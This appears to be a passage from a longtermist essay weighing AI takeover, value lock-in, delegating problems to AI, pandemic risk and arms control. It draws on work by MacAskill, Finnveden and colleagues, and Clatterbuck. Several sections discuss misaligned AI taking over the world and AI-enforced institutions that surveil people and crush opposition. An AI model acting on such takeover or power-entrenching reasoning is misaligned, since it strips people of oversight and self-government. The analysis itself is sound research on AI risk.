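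The case for treating these risks as longtermist causes rests on the assumption that human extinction would permanently end Earth-originating civilisation. MacAskill disputed this in an online discussion in May 2026. He estimated a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that some event by then meaningfully changes the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation. Counting only changes whose direction anyone could predict would lower the second figure, but he thought the gap would remain large.

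MacAskill's estimate concerns a different event from Ord's much higher figures, so the two are compatible. If AI takes control from humans, MacAskill expects it to spread through space anyway, so a takeover would change who guides the future but not end it. If a biological catastrophe killed everyone, he thinks another species capable of technology would probably evolve while Earth remains habitable.

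Other people pushed back, mostly on AI takeover. One said there were compelling arguments that a takeover would most likely lead to extinction. MacAskill replied that even after a takeover, he put the chance of humans surviving past 2100 at over 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. He reasoned that sustaining people would take a tiny share of the available resources, so only a few AI systems would need to care a little about keeping them alive. Another person thought a takeover would tend to kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%. The 1% estimate holds whether or not humans survive a takeover, as long as the AI goes on to settle space.

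The estimate is more open to doubt for pandemics, because there it depends on intelligent life evolving again. The absence of visible alien civilisations, which Amodei uses in his argument, is some evidence that technological life is rare. If the unlikely step was the origin of life or of complex cells, Earth has already passed it, and a second civilisation might well follow. But if it was the evolution of a species that builds technology, Earth might never produce another civilisation after human extinction.

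Even if another civilisation would probably arise after human extinction, extinction would still destroy much of the future's expected value. If there is an 80% chance that one arises, and its future would be worth half as much as ours, extinction destroys 60% of that value. The 0.15 points from halving pandemic risk over a 10-year wait are then equivalent to 0.09. If an AI civilisation would be worth something, the value of preventing a takeover needs a similar discount, though perhaps a smaller one, because an AI that has settled the galaxy leaves no room for another civilisation to arise.

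The same discussion also contains the main longtermist argument for preventing extinction. The effects of most things people do now wash out, meaning that they fade over time until they are negligible, but extinction is permanent. However, saving humanity this decade changes little in the long run if it dies out a few decades later. Work on pandemics and nuclear war therefore matters most if something later makes humanity's survival last. Similarly, work on power and values has lasting effects only if something prevents later generations from undoing them.

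## Could the AI transition fix values and institutions for good?

Many longtermists have put survival ahead of efforts to improve values and institutions because the effects of such efforts usually fade. A later parliament can repeal a reformer's good law, and a dictator can't choose what his great-grandchildren will believe. But if advanced AI let someone lock in values or institutions for millions of years, the content of those values might matter as much as survival. The argument for concentrating on AI would then extend to almost everything else longtermists care about.

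Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, answer the wash-out objection with the idea of a persistent state, a condition the world would probably stay in for an extremely long time once it got there. If the world could settle into either of two such states, one much better than the other, then anything that shifts the odds between them has lasting effects. Human extinction is their clearest example. Their other main examples are a takeover by a superintelligence and an authoritarian leader who gets superintelligence first, crushes all opposition and hands power to an AI that shares his goals.

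An action makes a lasting difference only if the state of the world it brings about lasts and, as Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the alternative would have lasted too. Vasco Grilo gave an example in a comment on Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). Even if the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasts forever, Grilo thinks campaigners only brought the change forward by 3 to 10 years, because the cages would have gone eventually without them.

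### How AI could hold a goal in place

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that AI will make very long-lasting institutions possible. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, so the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence.

An institution would first have to preserve its goal completely. Writing preserves only a little of what its author thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about moral problems raised by new technology. With AI, an institution could store a whole mind and consult it. The mind might be a digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that had spent a long time learning how the founders wanted hard cases decided.

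Protecting the stored file would be fairly easy. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong about 30 times in 100,000, and the majority of five is wrong about once in 100,000. With copies on several continents, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate effort could destroy them all.

The institution would then need AI systems that faithfully pursue the goal. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of the alignment problem would be enough. The systems need only be about as capable as people. Their makers could also use slow and expensive methods, since a dominant institution could ban unaligned AI that would otherwise compete with them. A ruler who distrusts his heirs might also settle for an AI that shares most of his values.

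Even an aligned system has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns might change its goals. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each big decision and tell it only what it needs to know. It could brief many copies in different ways and go with the majority, or have fresh copies supervise the systems that have been running longest. If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could keep the systems from seeing it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy or even all technological progress.

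Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this step than of the others, because they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. If the step fails because nobody solves alignment in time, they expect misaligned AI systems to take over the world, so ordinary human politics probably wouldn't resume.

Finally, the institution would have to survive outside threats. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mostly because dust would block the sunlight that crops need, but AI systems running on nuclear power don't need crops. Loyal AI systems could vastly outnumber human opponents, and the institution could have a separate one watch each person. It could probably use less surveillance as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping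 into unclaimed parts of space. The main doubt is about hacking, which might do worldwide damage if power is very centralised.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating. Stability for trillions of years would require space travel, and meeting aliens might end it. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

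### Why earlier regimes fell

No government has lasted close to a million years, which seems to count against the idea that AI could fix values and institutions permanently. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the usual causes of collapse may no longer apply.

Leaders age and die, and their successors change course. Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. If so, most dictators fall for other reasons, and longer lives alone wouldn't make regimes permanent.

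Soldiers and officials can also turn on a government, or stand aside while others overthrow it. Aligned AI systems in those jobs would remove this danger. This may be the biggest change AI would bring, since every ruler so far has depended on people who could refuse to cooperate.

New inventions can change a society's values. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These shocks would end once people had invented everything important. They might stop mattering sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it.

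Foreign powers are the hardest threat to a lasting institution to remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Only a world government, or something close to it, would end this threat, and aligned AI doesn't create one by itself. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that people could set up such a government if a large enough part of the world wanted to.

### What the argument leaves open

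Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in will be feasible, but say little about whether it will happen. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution they couldn't later change. Or perhaps most people would agree about what is good if they thought about it long enough, in which case early events would matter much less. They also don't claim that stability must take great effort. If people stopped dying, no important inventions remained and AI could serve any goal equally well, the world's values might settle without anyone planning it.

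Their main reason to expect lock-in is that there is so much time for it to happen. If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state that it won't leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the probability of lock-in is 63% within a thousand years and 99% within five thousand, but under 10% within the first century. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect lock-in during the AI transition, unless AI makes the yearly chance much higher.

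### Lasting influence within a lifetime

MacAskill thinks AI could well fix values and institutions for good. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he looks for events that could easily go either way, and whose effects last for a good part of civilisation's existence and change its expected value in a predictable direction. Society doesn't have to freeze for an event to meet these criteria. For example, if the United States rather than China came to dominate the world after superintelligence, its system of government might change many times, but which country had won could still matter in the far future.

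He describes seven mechanisms, and only some of them strictly need AI:

| Mechanism | How influence lasts | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced institutions | An AI with the founders' goals enforces their constitution | Essential |
| Immortality | The same people or minds stay in power | Essential for digital minds; medicine might extend human lives without it |
| Designed successors | People choose the preferences of those who come after them | Essential for AI successors; other technology might do this for children |
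| Self-modification | People make their own beliefs unshakeable | Easiest for digital minds; neuroscience might allow it in humans |
| Technological maturity | No new inventions upset the existing order | Brings it sooner |
| Global concentration of power | No rivals force change | Makes it more likely |
| Dominance of defence over attack, especially in space | Nobody can take what others hold | Brings it sooner |

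For most of these, AI matters because it would compress centuries of invention into years or decades. Someone who expects slower progress can accept nearly everything in the table and still think people will have a long time to prepare.

The first mechanism also works for treaties. Two countries could agree to build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty, provided each could inspect the other's systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a single country could use AI to make an irrevocable threat, such as a promise to retaliate even if doing so would greatly harm the country itself.

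A government could make its power permanent in stages. MacAskill suggests that a world government that could hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such periods add up to more than 10,000 years. If the government had a 10% chance of collapse in every period, it would have a 35% chance of lasting that long. If that chance started at 10% and halved each period, the government would have an 81% chance, and further periods would barely lower it. So the process works only if each period makes the next one much safer, and no past regime has managed that for long.

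MacAskill isn't very confident that these events will happen. He reasons that AGI will probably arrive this century, that even a small lead in AI could grow into a decisive one, and that people in power have usually tried to keep it. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better?* (August 2025), he estimated a more than 1 in 3 chance that an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in AI progress) would start within 10 years.

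Overall, he estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to things other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a big claim about one century, but two thirds of the variance would remain, which is a problem for anyone who says that all long-run value depends on how the AI transition goes.

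### Reasons to doubt it

Karnofsky wrote a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he named lock-in as one of the two weakest points in the series and called his own main discussion of it hand-wavy. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail, but it gives less detail on competition, the problem he thought technology was least likely to solve. A government with complete control at home can still face attack from abroad.

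He saw several ways competition could end. The first country to develop advanced AI might gain the equivalent of a several-century lead, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. He offered no strong evidence for any of these possibilities.

Karnofsky also thought the argument of his series would mostly hold without lock-in, because this could still be the last chance to shape the handover from a world run by humans to one run by something else. That may be enough to make the century important, but longtermists also need the effects to last. If billions of years of unpredictable events follow the handover, its influence on the far future could fade like that of any other event.

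The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that immortality doesn't keep values stable, because firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and their values still change. Finnveden and colleagues have a good answer, since a city can't bring back its founders but an institution could restart an unchanged copy of an AI.

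Hanson also doubted that anyone would take over the world, because he thought it would require a sudden leap by a single AI system, which he considered unlikely. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes a route to dominance that doesn't require war. A country or company that grabbed the solar system's unclaimed resources could get around a billion times the energy that sunlight brings to Earth, then outgrow everyone else. Its rivals would still have to let this happen. Hanson's stronger objection is to the institutions MacAskill wants, which would limit competition between values and protect a long period of moral reflection. Hanson thinks institutions strong enough to do this could themselves cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears.

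Hutchinson's doubt is more general. She has a strong intuition that nobody can predictably affect the very long run, since most effects fade within years or centuries. She accepts that immortal dictators might change this. But new technology has often upset the balance of power, and transformative AI would bring an unusual amount of it at once. She doesn't fully trust her intuition, since the world after superintelligence may be unrecognisable. She now gives somewhat more priority to risks that don't involve extinction.

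MacAskill's reply compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles into one slot. In a simpler version from a commenter on his summary, social change mostly follows changes in technology, the economy and population, so it will slow when they slow after a burst of growth. If this is right, Hutchinson and MacAskill are describing different stages, with upheaval during the AI transition and stability after it. Today's institutions would have to survive the upheaval to benefit from the stability. A group that gained power during the upheaval would also have an excuse for surveillance that entrenches it, because the same surveillance can catch people trying to make bioweapons.

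### If survival can last, can values?

Longtermists who treat humanity's survival as the exception to wash-out, the fading of an action's effects over time, expect survival to become secure once people have settled the stars. *An epistemic critique of longtermism* points out that nobody can be nearly as confident that a change in values would last.

In the discussion under Hutchinson's post, Ben Millwood replied that if space settlement makes humanity too spread out to destroy, it may give ideas and social structures the same chance of lasting. But survival would be much more secure than any particular set of values, because civilisation survives if a single settlement does. Suppose people settle 100 star systems, and each independently has an even chance of dying out over some long period. The chance that all of them die out is less than 1 in 10³⁰. If each instead has an even chance of abandoning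 its founding values, about half will abandon them. Making values last in the other half would still be an enormous effect.

Much depends on whether the first settlers keep what they claim. One commenter thought the first missions to other galaxies would probably lock in their values. Hutchinson expected early probes to be so slow that better ones would overtake them. A probe travelling at half the speed of light takes 200 years to reach a star 100 light years away, so one travelling at 99% of light speed could leave almost a century later and still arrive first. If the first probe already travels at 99% of light speed, a faster one must leave within about a year to overtake it. For a galaxy a million light years away, that window grows to about 10,000 years. The first wave would therefore lock in less than it seems to, unless its probes travelled extremely close to the speed of light. MacAskill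 thinks they could, since the sun puts out enough energy in minutes or hours to send small craft to every reachable galaxy.

Wash-out is also a problem for people who want to concentrate on AI takeover. If an AI that takes over would build a lasting civilisation of its own, as MacAskill expects, then preventing takeover mainly improves the quality of the future. Someone who thinks nobody can predictably affect that quality can't give this as a longtermist reason to prevent takeover. They could reply that human futures resemble one another far more than they resemble any AI future. But MacAskill thinks human futures could differ dramatically in value.

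### Possible, likely and steerable

Absorbing is the version of the subsumption claim that requires the least from this argument. If AI might make institutions permanent, people who want reforms to last have a reason to plan for the AI transition, even if they think permanence is fairly unlikely.

A small chance of lock-in can account for most of a reform's expected life. Suppose later generations have a 1% chance each year of repealing a reform, which gives it an expected life of 100 years. A 1 in 1,000 chance that AI makes it last a million years adds another 1,000 years. An argument based on this total relies mostly on an unlikely outcome, and Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism as a whole may similarly depend on small chances of very large benefits.

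Undercutting requires lock-in to be likely and soon. It also requires current work on values to have no effect on which values become permanent, which is hard to believe, because the people who write an AI-enforced constitution will draw on existing ideas. MacAskill suggests that the liberal values of the US Constitution could become permanent in this way if the United States wins the race to superintelligence. A document written in 1787 by people who knew nothing about AI would then have shaped the far future through AI.

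Outweighing needs people to be able to steer the outcome as well. Let L be the chance that the transition locks something in, d the amount by which some work raises the chance of the better outcome, and G the difference in value between the outcomes. The gain is

L × d × G

Suppose L is a third and G is 20 points on the scale where the best achievable future is worth 100. Halving pandemic risk over a 10-year wait for AI raised the chance of survival by 0.15 percentage points, which is worth about 0.075 points if the future is worth 50. To match that, d would have to be a little over 1 percentage point. A large, well-aimed effort may achieve that, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate d.

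The evidence on steering is the thinnest. Tarsney cites research in which the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance within about five years but stayed above it. MacAskill writes in *How to Make the Future Better* that the case for this work "stands or falls" with the concrete actions available, and he calls his own suggestions only potential actions so far.

Steering is easier to defend when the aim is to prevent a particular disaster. MacAskill expects a global dictator to be more likely than most people to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, so keeping such a person out of power would probably be good under almost any view of how the future should go. Choosing a constitution for the next million years would require far more agreement, and a mistake might be impossible to correct.

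## Can other problems be left for AI to solve?

Anyone who doubts that people today can choose good institutions for the far future might prefer to leave the choice to an AI that reasons better than they do. The same reasoning applies to vaccines, climate policy and most other things longtermists work on.

### Delegating and waiting

The case for leaving other problems to AI considers two possibilities. If a superintelligence is misaligned, it takes over, and earlier work on other problems stops mattering. If it is aligned, it will do research and planning far better than people can, so they can ask it to design vaccines and draft treaties. On this argument, alignment is the only problem people need to solve beforehand. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call this the "all or nothing" view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025) and describe it as common among people who expect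 superintelligence.

They reject leaving other problems for AI to solve as a general rule, but accept it for some work. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs with present methods only helps patients who need them before that happens. If present research would find a drug in 2032 and AI would find it in 2035, the research gives patients the drug three years earlier. If present research would take until 2040, it gives them no benefit.

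Having a malaria drug three years earlier could save many lives, so a global health charity has good reason not to wait for AI. A longtermist has less reason, because three years is a tiny part of a future lasting many thousands of centuries. The delegation argument is therefore stronger against longtermist projects than near-term ones. To answer it, a longtermist has to show that something irreversible could happen during those three years, or that AI's solution might never be used.

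There is an argument for waiting even if AI solves none of these problems. AI may change which problems are most pressing, what is technically and politically possible, what things cost and even what people value. Those changes would make present plans obsolete, so it would be sensible to save money, keep options open and start again once the changes have settled. Clatterbuck and her colleagues at Rethink Priorities reply that if AI is as likely to help a plan as to hurt it, the possibilities cancel out and the plan is still the best option available.

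Uncertainty about what a project will be worth after the AI transition can be a reason to wait, even if its expected value stays the same. Suppose a project is worth 10 units today and will be worth either 0 or 20 after the transition, with equal chances, so the average is still 10. A funder who waits will learn the project's actual value, and can move the money to another project worth 10 if that value is 0. Waiting is then worth 15 on average, which is better than acting now unless the delay itself destroys more than a third of the 15.

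Delay destroys value. Clatterbuck and her colleagues point out that if everyone in a field stops work, the field loses its experts and funding, and there may be nobody left to use the new information. They also expect some current knowledge to stay useful. AI might lead to chickens that suffer less, or differently, but people who understand chicken suffering today will see sooner what has changed. The greatest loss from waiting, though, is probably the opportunities that disappear in the meantime.

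### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this pace, they imagine that every invention and idea from 1925 to 2025 had arrived within ten years. Astronauts would have landed on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who helped negotiate the real settlement, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

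Faster technological progress doesn't make people think faster, and elections and committees keep to their schedules. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their forecast is based on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In 2025 they estimated that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold and the models' efficiency about 10-fold. Once AI does roughly as much research as people do, total research effort should therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

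More research effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress, because the easy discoveries run out and researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, which includes both effects, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative projection, where training runs stop growing, research effort still increases ten-million-fold.

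That leaves a margin of a thousand, so fairly large errors in the growth rates wouldn't overturn the conclusion. The conclusion depends more on what counts as a century of progress. They measure the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance rapidly while medicine made no progress. That might meet their definition without causing many of the upheavals they worry about. They expect laboratory sciences to speed up too, because AI could design far better experiments and robots could eventually run them, but this claim has much less support than the growth rates do.

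They call the most important consequences "grand challenges", meaning developments whose handling significantly affects how good present and future life is. AI takeover is one, and so are the new weapons, seizures of power and claims on space that have come up already. Others are less familiar:

- **Bigger arsenals.** If industry grew a thousandfold, nuclear stockpiles could grow with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's weapons but much more likely with vastly more of them.
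- **Waste heat.** Fusion plants that produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees, without any greenhouse gas.
- **Digital minds.** Nobody knows which AI systems, if any, are conscious or what they are owed. If each running copy had a vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would win elections.
- **Persuasion.** AI could argue skilfully for any falsehood. People might also respond by distrusting every argument, including the good ones.

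Most of these are not questions about how to build AI, just as most of the Industrial Revolution's problems were not about steam engines. The list is also certainly incomplete, since hardly anyone in 1925 could have foreseen the main problems of the next century.

### Problems that come too early to delegate

A superintelligence can't help with a problem that arises before it exists. People could use weaker AI to seize a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, because AI systems would find a takeover easier with powerful human allies. Once such a group is in charge, nobody else can use a later superintelligence to restore democracy, because the group controls the AI.

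In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes before the problem itself. Governments are now working out rules for autonomous weapons that could affect how many countries later build drone armies. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Some preparation takes years. Diplomats need time to negotiate treaties, and officials need time to learn enough to judge AI's advice. Politicians and chief executives also serve for years, so voters and company boards may choose the people who will be in charge of superintelligence well before it exists.

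Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, so in principle both could commit now to sharing. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to agree to this. Similarly, nearly everyone in the United States might currently agree that no small group should be able to take over the government, but it will be harder to act on that agreement once particular people can see that they might be able to do so themselves.

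Delegating problems to AI also takes preparation. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects companies to hand work to AI quickly and governments to do so much more slowly, because of procurement rules, worries about data privacy and doubts about the legitimacy of letting AI decide. Officials can loosen some of those rules now. Developers can also decide whether an AI adviser flatters politicians or challenges them, and whether it will help politicians grab power. During an intelligence explosion, getting good advice to a government a few months sooner might make an enormous difference.

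Sometimes people can keep a question open until AI can help answer it. For example, countries could agree that nobody may send settlers' probes beyond the Solar System for now, and leave the question of who should own the stars until they have better advice. Someone would have to negotiate that pause before the first probe leaves.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that nanotechnology and methods of reshaping human preferences will probably arrive late in the explosion, and that preparing for them now therefore has limited value beyond training a few experts.

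Their arguments work well against the claim that alignment is the only preparation worth making. They do less to support other longtermist causes, because nearly all the examples concern power, rules or decisions during the AI transition. They don't support a carbon-removal programme due to deliver in 2060, for example. The arguments therefore support absorbing, where other causes still matter as part of the preparation for AI, but they don't rebut undercutting for slow projects that have no bearing on the transition.

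### A test for which problems AI can solve

Clatterbuck and her colleagues propose a way to judge individual projects instead of whole causes. They ask what has to go right for a project to succeed, and they distinguish four dimensions:

- innovation, which means finding a solution that works
- economics, which means making it affordable
- politics and law
- culture and social attitudes

They then ask how good AI is likely to be on each dimension, whether AI will also help people who want the project to fail, and how soon the project will have its effects.

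Clatterbuck and her colleagues give HIV treatment as an example of a project that looks purely scientific. Researchers have produced highly effective drugs, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure that got those drugs to patients. The paper cites an estimate that political failure of this kind will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

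This matters for delegation, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. If a project needs all four dimensions to go right, and each independently has an even chance, the project has a 6.25% chance of success. If AI makes innovation and affordability certain, that rises to 25%, which is still low. The human part also becomes more valuable. Before AI, campaigners who raise the chance of political success from 50% to 60% add 1.25 percentage points to the project's chances. Afterwards, the same campaign adds 5 points.

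For some problems, AI can also help both sides. Meat companies can use it to make factory farming cheaper while researchers use it to make alternatives to meat, so human effort may decide which side comes out ahead. Malaria is different because no industry would profit from using AI to defend the parasite.

The last part of the test is time to impact, since AI is more likely to overtake a slow project. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of outreach to school and college students, which looks much less valuable if transformative AI is expected in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045. Slow work that improves the AI transition is an exception, since AI may multiply its effect.

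### AI and problems that need insight

When Clatterbuck and her colleagues wrote the test, AI did best at problems with a huge number of options to search, plenty of data and a clear measure of success. They thought it was weaker at problems that needed insight, were poorly defined or had little data.

The doubt about insight now looks wrong, at least in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of these problems in full and special cases of another 27%. Within days, three proofs were dropped and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal in new mathematics. Complete computer-checked proofs accompanied 42% of the results, though nobody had yet confirmed that their formal statements matched the original problems. Only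 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which an AI can search for with less understanding than a general proof requires. An average result took roughly three hours of ordinary computing.

Mathematicians saw ideas in the proofs too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer calls two of the solutions "deeply creative". Both use a technique he had used in his own work to solve problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The AI built on a human idea there, as most mathematicians do. In November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the leading systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems.

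These results don't remove the other half of the doubt. A mathematical problem has an exact statement, and anyone with the right training or software can check the answer, but neither is true of making a great-power war less likely. A funder also can't choose which problems AI will solve. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it got results on roughly 9%. That rate is impressive for problems that experts had failed to solve, but it is a poor reason to stop work on any particular problem.

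Solving a problem also doesn't put the solution to use. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results. He still thought it foolish to dismiss them, because progress in mathematics eventually brings the rest of science along, and he had no doubt that people who understood the ideas would find uses for some of them. But this progress doesn't change the economic, political and cultural dimensions. If anything, easier innovation makes it more likely that one of those holds a project back.

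### A vaccine and a treaty

The test gives very different results for two longtermist projects, a broad-spectrum vaccine and a treaty that limits dangerous weapons. The vaccine would protect against a whole family of viruses, including some that nobody has seen yet.

| | Broad-spectrum vaccine | Arms-control treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | AI can help a great deal with design; trials still take time | AI can help with inspection methods and drafting |
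| Economics | Cheaper to make, but someone must pay before there is an outbreak | Usually a smaller obstacle |
| Politics and law | Regulators must approve trials and use | The main obstacle, since governments can refuse |
| Culture | People must be willing to take it | Armies and the public must accept limits |
| Does AI help the other side? | Yes, if attackers design viruses to evade it | Yes, if states use it to cheat or gain from having no limits |
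| Time to impact | Years, less if trials and approval speed up | Often years, and the chance may pass |

The search for vaccine candidates is the part most suited to delegation. MacAskill expects that AI could invent many excellent new drugs, but they would still need human trials and regulatory approval. Even small rules can delay approval. During Covid, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their main trial results. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one possible reason is a requirement to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

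If AI will soon be good at vaccine design, the best work now is probably to set up trial sites, factories and faster approval, and to persuade governments to pay for protection against a virus that doesn't exist yet. Someone who expects AI to take decades should also fund the search for a vaccine. The longtermist value of both kinds of work depends on how likely a pandemic is to do permanent damage before the vaccine is ready. On Ord's estimates, that chance is small for a 10-year wait. The vaccine would also need updating, because attackers could use the same AI to get around it.

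In 2026, states had a chance to start negotiating a treaty on one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's own examples of a closing window, the rules on autonomous weapons. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), which met in November to review it. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the parties still couldn't agree to negotiate any.

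Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Because the convention works by consensus, the states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no clear content or settled legal status.

A cleverer draft would probably not have changed this, because Russia objected to negotiating at all. Some treaties fail for reasons that AI could fix, such as when two states both want a deal but are afraid to reveal the secrets that would make one possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could look at both sides' secrets, agree on terms and forget everything else, but this would help only when both sides want a deal.

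Still, one failed conference of human diplomats in Geneva is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could achieve. It might find a bargain that no diplomat has thought of, or be extremely persuasive. Clatterbuck and her colleagues admit that their scepticism may come from a failure of imagination. The conference's failure is also a problem for those who want to fund arms control now. If a project does badly on the test, AI is unlikely to finish it alone, but people may not be able to finish it either. Funders still have to ask what another year of diplomacy would achieve under the same consensus rule.

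### Would AI solve alignment too?

If AI will soon do research better than people, that presumably includes alignment research. Clatterbuck and her colleagues use this point against those who would delegate every problem except alignment to AI. They make a similar point about waiting. Future AI systems will differ from present ones, as will the laws and companies around them, so much of today's work on AI could become obsolete along with work on other problems.

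People can't leave all alignment research to AI, because they need some of it done before they can trust an AI to do the rest. But this applies only to the research needed to reach that point. Developers might first align a system that is about as good as a human researcher, then have it work on aligning its more capable successors. Human alignment research would be essential up to that handover and would matter much less after it. If the handover comes in four years, a research programme on aligning far more powerful systems that won't produce results for eight years could be left to AI, as the search for drugs could.

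Work on AI can also do harm, so we can't assume that a project helps the transition just because it is about AI. Clatterbuck and her colleagues point out that people worried about AI risk caused much of the past acceleration in AI, partly by founding and funding companies.

MacAskill's experience is some evidence that early work can last. He attended seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, found them frustrating and thought they would have little impact. He now considers that work enormously influential, and says most people don't know where the ideas came from. But this is one participant's recollection of one success, and we can infer little from it about how many other early ideas disappeared. The work's lasting influence was also mainly on how people think about the problem. If that is typical, researchers who expect an upheaval should put more effort into working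 out what the problems are than into detailed solutions for systems that don't exist yet.

The argument that a problem can be left for AI to solve therefore also applies to some AI work, though not to the most urgent alignment research, because the harm from doing that research too late could be permanent. The same is true of defences against an engineered pandemic or a seizure of power that happens before superintelligence is available to help. A funder who closes a vaccine programme because AI will be able to do the job better before the results arrive should, to be consistent, apply the same test to every alignment project.

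## Which ways of shaping the long-run future do not run through AI?

A funder who applies the same tests to AI work and other work may still overlook longtermists' general argument for improving the quality of the far future. None of its premises is about AI, so if it works, some projects might be worth funding for the far future's sake even if nobody ever builds transformative AI.

### The case for changing the trajectory

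In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead pictures the world's development as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and other things over time. Some good actions mostly bring benefits soon afterwards. Others speed up development, so the world moves along the same curves faster. A third kind, trajectory changes, alters the curves themselves. Thomas Edison mostly sped things up, because someone else would have invented the light bulb a bit later. The US Constitution is an example of a trajectory change, because it could easily have been a different document and is now hard to change.

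Beckstead uses "trajectory change" broadly enough to include preventing extinction, which raises the expected value of the whole future by some fraction. He points out that other things could do the same, such as teaching the next generation slightly better moral values, which might permanently improve norms and politics by a small amount. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve, and the value of changing the future as the area between the old curve and the new one.

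*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, uses much the same two factors as MacAskill's V = S × F model. P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. Moving from a baseline b to an action x changes the expected value by

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. In the paper's example, governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming an authoritarian world government, which would make the future 5% worse for as long as it lasts. If a good future is worth 100, forming the government lowers the expected value from 99 to 95. Someone who cared only about existential risk would form it anyway.

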